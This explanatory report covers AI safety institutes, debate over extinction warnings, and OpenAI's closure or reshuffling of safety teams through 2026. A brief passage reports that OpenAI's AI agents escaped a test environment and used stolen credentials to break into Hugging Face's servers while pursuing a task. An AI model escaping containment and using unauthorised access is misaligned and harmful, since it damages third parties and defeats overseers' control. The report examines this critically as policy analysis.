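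On 21 July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models, protect them from theft and share information about risks. Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined the forum in 2024.

| | UK institute | US institute | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task | Test advanced models, research their safety and share findings | Develop tests and guidance for safe AI | Agree on good practice, support research and share information with governments |
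| Early money | £100 million | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2024 | Just over $10 million for outside research, partly from philanthropists |
| Staff in the 2025 headcount | 75, of whom 50 are technical | 10 | Not listed |
| Power over companies | None | None | None, except what members agree |

The British institute received roughly twelve times as much money as the American one, even though most of the companies whose models it wanted to test were American. It could pay enough to attract researchers from those companies, and its leaders wanted to show that a government could understand AI as well as the people building it. Both institutes still needed the companies' permission to test models before release.

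The European Union is a less clear case. Its AI Office (50 staff in the headcount) opened in 2024 to help enforce the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. ChatGPT led politicians to add stricter rules for general-purpose models, but the EU would probably have needed some body to enforce the law in any case.

In February 2025 Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on national security and crime, including cyberattacks, fraud and images of child sexual abuse, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It kept the job of testing models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the Commerce Department also told it to assess foreign AI systems and resist foreign regulation that the department considered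 burdensome.

Public opinion does not explain these changes. Pew's measure of concern hardly moved between 2024 and 2025, and concern about extinction in YouGov's polling rose six points between March 2025, just before the American change, and June, just after it. But both countries had new governments. Labour won power in Britain in July 2024, and President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office. Expert warnings had helped to create both bodies, but politicians could rewrite the institutes' mandates without obviously losing votes.

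### Did companies promote the fear?

When the heads of three AI companies signed a statement about extinction, some critics suspected that they had something to gain, such as regulation that would keep out smaller competitors. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. A large company can afford lawyers and testing teams much more easily than a start-up or a group of volunteers who give their model away.

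OpenAI's behaviour gave the critics some support. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of the AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. The Frontier Model Forum also gave its founders a chance to define good practice before legislators did.

But the companies got institutes with no power to stop a release, rather than licences that would have protected them from competition. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes, and the governor vetoed it. Companies that had spread fear to get strict rules should have welcomed at least some of them. Their conduct better fits the aim of showing concern while keeping most obligations voluntary. They could have had that aim and still believed what they had signed. OpenAI's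 founders had written about extinction in private emails since 2015, when they had no product to protect.

Bostrom, MIRI and others had spread fear of AI for years, so the companies did not invent it. The pause letter did more than the later statement to start the public debate, and it asked the companies to stop their most valuable work.

Critics also say that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and faked pornography. In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial against "fearmongering narratives", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee also thought fears of extinction were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophes. The article adds that rich countries' focus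 on existential risk can draw investment into the digital economy while people in poorer countries bear the costs.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant read five headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, five about its present harms, five about its benefits, or none at all. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

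Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference was just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The effect did not appear in the third experiment, which was the largest.

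These experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. They cannot show how years of coverage affect people, and they did not include ministers or grantmakers, who do have fixed budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, likewise concludes that the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open.

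The British institute's 2025 decision to stop working on bias is probably the best example of a government moving attention away from a present harm. But ministers justified it by citing crime and national security rather than extinction, and crimes such as fraud and child abuse imagery are present harms too.

Some critics blame talk of extinction for the surge in AI investment, because it makes the technology sound powerful enough to be very profitable. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the resulting rush made people worry more. This is more convincing for 2023 than for the decade before, when fear of Google's lead in AI helped persuade Musk and others to fund OpenAI.

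If AI companies hoped that warnings would make people trust them, they have failed. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in their leaders, and 86% wanted the companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI down.

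## Why have some companies dissolved or reorganised their safety teams?

OpenAI closed three safety teams between May 2024 and February 2026. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded a fourth, which the company denies. OpenAI's leaders say they are moving safety work closer to the people who build the models, while several researchers who left say the company put products ahead of safety. That criticism fits the closure of the first team, Superalignment, well, but the evidence on the later teams is more mixed.

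| Team | Founding aim | Leaders | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, July 2023 to May 2024 | Solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Other research teams |
| AGI Readiness, until October 2024 | Prepare OpenAI and society for AGI | Miles Brundage | The chief economist, Mission Alignment and other teams |
| Mission Alignment, September 2024 to February 2026 | Accounts differ | Joshua Achiam | Other teams |
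| Preparedness, from late 2023 | Assess and limit catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models | Aleksander Madry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, then Dylan Scandinaro | Separate leaders for each kind of risk |

### The computing power promised to Superalignment

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction, and that they had no way to control it. They argued that RLHF would not be enough, because people could not reliably judge a system much cleverer than themselves. The new team would try to build an AI system about as good as a person at alignment research, then use large amounts of computing power to have it do much of the remaining work. To test their methods, the researchers planned to deliberately train misaligned models and see whether they could detect the misalignment. OpenAI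 promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, had voted to fire Altman in November 2023. He soon said he regretted it, but never returned to work at the company. He and Leike left in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was closing the team and moving them to other jobs. The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’* reports that John Schulman, another co-founder, took over Leike's responsibilities. Schulman left for Anthropic less than three months later.

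Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). When he resigned, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

The complaint about computing power is well supported. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people who knew the team's work, and all of them said it had never received close to 20%. Senior managers also routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between the company's quarterly budgets.

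This doesn't quite prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% at first and most of the rest in the final year. At 5% a year, OpenAI would have needed to give the team only about 4% before closing it. OpenAI had also promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, with the Superalignment team as its main bet, so it could have counted work by other teams. But it closed the team before the later years, when it could have caught up, and did not respond when Kahn asked for comment.

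The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power then grew fivefold, the promised amount would be 4% of the new total and easier to provide.

Most of Kahn's sources said the chip shortage got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, when the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. One said the team had been short of chips from the start. If that is right, the shortage arose mainly because OpenAI's leaders preferred to use the chips for other things, rather than because of the quarrel over Altman.

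Altman and Brockman replied to Leike that OpenAI needed rigorous testing, a tight feedback loop and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn thought they wanted more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. That is a reasonable view of research but a poor reason to close Superalignment, whose plan relied on experiments with existing models rather than mainly on theory. In December 2023 the team published an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

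The evidence doesn't show that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously, though an article in Lawfare argues that this best explains the closure. OpenAI's founders had always believed that only a leading developer could influence how AI turned out. People who believe that can worry a great deal about catastrophe and still use scarce chips to stay ahead.

More researchers left OpenAI after Leike. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there and quit in April 2024, said that about 30 staff had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 of them remained by August (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He thought those who left had given up one by one, without coordinating. A company spokesperson responded that OpenAI was proud of its record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

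Kokotajlo was a critic of OpenAI. When he left, the company required departing staff to sign an agreement not to disparage it, or lose shares they had already earned. He refused so that he could keep criticising it, though his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he had not known about the rule, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its exit papers. Because of the rule, nobody can assume that staff who left quietly before the change were content.

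### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

*OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) describes Brundage's AGI Readiness team as working on policies to help both OpenAI and society at large. Brundage resigned in October 2024 after six years at the company, and OpenAI divided up his team. Its economic researchers moved under the new chief economist, and the rest of the staff joined other teams. Brundage helped to move some of the team's projects to Mission Alignment.

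Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He said OpenAI's leaders would probably agree, and distinguished being ready now from being on course to be ready in time. He left partly because he felt OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too restrictive, and partly because he thought he had already told its executives most of what he had to say.

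His departure was much friendlier than Leike's. OpenAI offered to support his later work, and he urged colleagues who cared about the mission to stay. But OpenAI broke up its AGI readiness team while the team's head was publicly saying that the company was not ready for AGI.

Altman had announced the Mission Alignment team a month earlier, on 25 September 2024, with Achiam in charge. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team was meant to promote the company's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. By contrast, Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes OpenAI's description of the team as working to make AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Gizmodo treats the team as the apparent successor to Superalignment.

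Platformer's description seems more accurate, because the team inherited projects from Brundage's policy group. The team also had only seven members, too few to replace a research group of 25 that had wanted a fifth of the company's computing power. Both descriptions could be partly right if some of the seven did research.

By February 2026 OpenAI had closed Mission Alignment and moved all seven members to other teams. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist" and left in July. The closure is weak evidence that OpenAI cut technical safety research, because other teams were doing most of it. It may still have mattered inside the company. If Platformer is right, the seven were paid to remind their colleagues of OpenAI's founding promise, and that work is easy to drop once each of them has a new manager and other tasks.

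### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

Preparedness was more directly involved in releases than any of the other teams. OpenAI set it up to find out whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, manipulate people, or act dangerously on its own. Its tests supplied the evidence for OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's Preparedness team had trouble keeping a leader. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's head, MIT professor Madry, to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Quiñonero Candela, left the post the following spring to become what he called an intern on a healthcare project. A company spokesperson said at the time that several teams now shared the work. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness.

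Five months later OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, and WIRED reported on 10 July that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Saachi Jain became interim head under Glaese. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

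That same month, OpenAI revealed the attack on Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. Fortune (2026) reports that the breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

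According to the *Financial Times*, OpenAI disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and gave its work on biological risks, cyberattacks and other dangers to senior staff in existing teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the story, then added a reply from an OpenAI spokesperson: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, and they all report to Jain. The Next Web admits it should have asked OpenAI before publishing, and notes that the *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report.

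Both accounts describe separate leaders for separate risks, but they disagree about whether those people still make up a team. OpenAI did not name a head of Preparedness in its reply, and Scandinaro now studies self-improving AI. OpenAI probably kept the work, and apparently the staff, but it no longer seems to have a separate leader whose whole job is to assess catastrophic risk. Jain comes closest, though her role also covers other safety work.

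Dividing the work by subject could leave gaps. The agents that hacked Hugging Face had also escaped from a test meant to contain them. A cybersecurity specialist might focus on how skilfully they broke in and overlook why they tried. Jain would have to notice that two of her leaders were each seeing only part of the same problem.

The framework still affected what OpenAI did the following month. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, its next model. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports.

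On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the critical level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra two days later, only 27 days after the first warning, with stronger protections outlined in its *Safety overview* (2026).

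### Commercial pressure or closer integration?

OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to simplify its organisation that summer. It was preparing to go public at a valuation of perhaps $1 trillion. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* puts its annualised revenue at about $40 billion, behind an estimated $47 billion at Anthropic. Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests", and the company had closed its video app, Sora. One person told the *Financial Times* of "a bubbling sense of anxiety that they're not focused enough on the ball". Under such pressure, safety research that earns nothing and sometimes delays a launch is an obvious candidate for cuts.

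Brockman gave a different reason, saying that more advanced models needed more robust safeguards and that the changes would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together. There is a serious argument for this. The Next Web points out that people may send warnings to a central safety team and then do nothing about them, while the engineers who know a model best take no part in assessing it. A separate team can also be weak. Superalignment had a famous co-founder in charge and a public promise of resources, but still could not get chips.

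Separate safety teams have advantages that are hard to reproduce inside a product group. Their members can oppose a launch without opposing their own manager, and they can spend years studying a danger that no current model poses. If something goes wrong, regulators and journalists know whose judgement to question.

A company can get some of the benefits of both arrangements by placing safety testers beside the engineers but having them report to someone who is not responsible for the launch date. OpenAI does this only in part. The leaders for each risk report to Jain, who is responsible only for safety, but she reports to Glaese, who is also responsible for research.

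The explanations based on commercial pressure and integration can also both be true. In his memo on the July merger, Mark Chen cited faster training and shorter release cycles. Even if competition caused the change, moving safety staff closer to the models could still be the best response to it. It then matters whether the safety staff gained or lost power, and four kinds of evidence would help to settle that.

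The most important evidence would be about who can stop a release. The slowdown of Astra shows that somebody at OpenAI could delay a model, even soon after the reported breakup of Preparedness, but OpenAI has not said who made the decision. The delay was also in the company's commercial interest, since a second hacking scandal before the share sale would have been very expensive. A harder test would be whether OpenAI's safety staff could hold back a model for months while a competitor was about to release its own.

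Preparedness did not have the final say even when it was clearly a single team. Under the framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership decides. A board committee led by the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter can also delay a release. If OpenAI published the recommendations and showed which ones its leaders overruled, outsiders could compare the record before and after July 2026.

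Figures for computing power would be almost as useful, and much harder to misrepresent than an organisation chart. The Superalignment team's shortage of computing power is the strongest evidence that OpenAI neglected it. There are no comparable figures for the later teams, so outsiders can't tell whether integration gave safety researchers more computing power or less. Anthropic already publishes a snapshot of how it divides its computing power. OpenAI could do the same, preferably with a consistent definition of safety research from year to year.

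Publications are a weaker guide, because a team that helps engineers fix a model may have less time to write papers. The number of papers reveals less than whether a company publishes findings that embarrass it. OpenAI does fairly well by that measure on Astra, since it announced a dangerous ability before anyone forced it to. But Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish. Brundage made a similar but milder complaint.

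Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, Achiam, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, among those who left OpenAI within about a month. The company also lost its head of revenue, its former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy in the same period, and one of Axios' sources called the changes a long-overdue clearing out of weak leaders. The safety departures look bad for OpenAI, but they would be stronger evidence that it neglects safety if safety staff were leaving faster than comparable researchers elsewhere in the company, and no published figures show that.

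The closures have not obviously reduced the number of people who work on safety. Olson's rough count for OpenAI in 2026 was about 200, while Kokotajlo's count in 2024 started from about 30. These counts are not comparable, because Kokotajlo included only people who worked on AGI. OpenAI may well have far more safety staff than in 2024 but fewer who study the dangers of superintelligence.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026. He wrote in an essay for *The Atlantic* that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next, leaving too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He also told NPR that the company's culture is broken (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). His complaint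 is mostly about speed, and Chen had described much the same speed in his memo, but they disagree about whether a reorganisation can make up for it.

That month OpenAI also fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News reports that the company accused them of breaking clear rules on sensitive information and denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

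Neither side has published enough to settle the matter. A company has to protect secrets, and a researcher can break a sensible rule for a good reason. But the firings could do harm even if OpenAI was within its rights. The three fear that colleagues will now be slower to disagree openly. Outside evaluators who work inside OpenAI depend on what staff are willing to tell them, and staff now have a reason to say less.

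### Do other companies show the same pattern?

Microsoft and Meta broke up comparable teams before OpenAI did. Microsoft had about 30 people in its ethics and society team in 2020, moved most of them elsewhere in 2022 and laid off the remaining handful in March 2023. That November, Meta split up its Responsible AI team and sent most of its members to work on generative AI products. At the time, both companies were hurrying to compete with ChatGPT or build on it. These teams mostly dealt with harms such as unfair treatment of users, so their closure is little evidence of how companies treat preparation for superintelligence. Microsoft also continued such work after closing its team, and still had a large responsible AI staff a year later.

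xAI hardly had a safety team to dissolve. Two of its co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, left within a day of each other in February 2026. Tech Brew (2026) reports that their farewells sounded friendly, while Musk implied that he had pushed them out. Neither man gave safety as a reason there, so their exits say more about turnover at xAI than about its attitude to risk.

Google DeepMind has spread safety work across the company but kept its AGI Safety and Alignment Team. That is some evidence that a company can bring safety work closer to its products and still keep a separate group for longer-term dangers.

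Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026 over a contract that let the US Department of War use Google's models for any lawful purpose, without a ban on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He had spent months trying to prevent the deal. More than 250 colleagues signed his petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and he proposed a body to review military uses. Demis Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, who Turner says did not act on the proposal before Google signed.

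Hassabis, Dean and DeepMind pledged in 2018 not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. Google removed the ban on weapons from its AI principles in 2025, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. He says the company's principles have not changed, which is hard to reconcile with that edit. Turner's case differs from the pattern at OpenAI because Google did not break up his team. His case suggests that a company should not be judged by whether its safety team survives, since the researchers may have no say over the decisions that trouble them most.

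Anthropic has lost safety staff too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that he gave no specific reason, but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions there. The company also gained Leike within weeks of his leaving OpenAI, and Schulman followed him that August but stayed only about six months.

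Unlike OpenAI, which closed safety teams, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to work such as alignment in November 2026. It did so under the same pressure from investors and competitors that critics blame for OpenAI's closures. Such pressure may make a company more likely to break up its safety teams, but its leaders can still decide against it.
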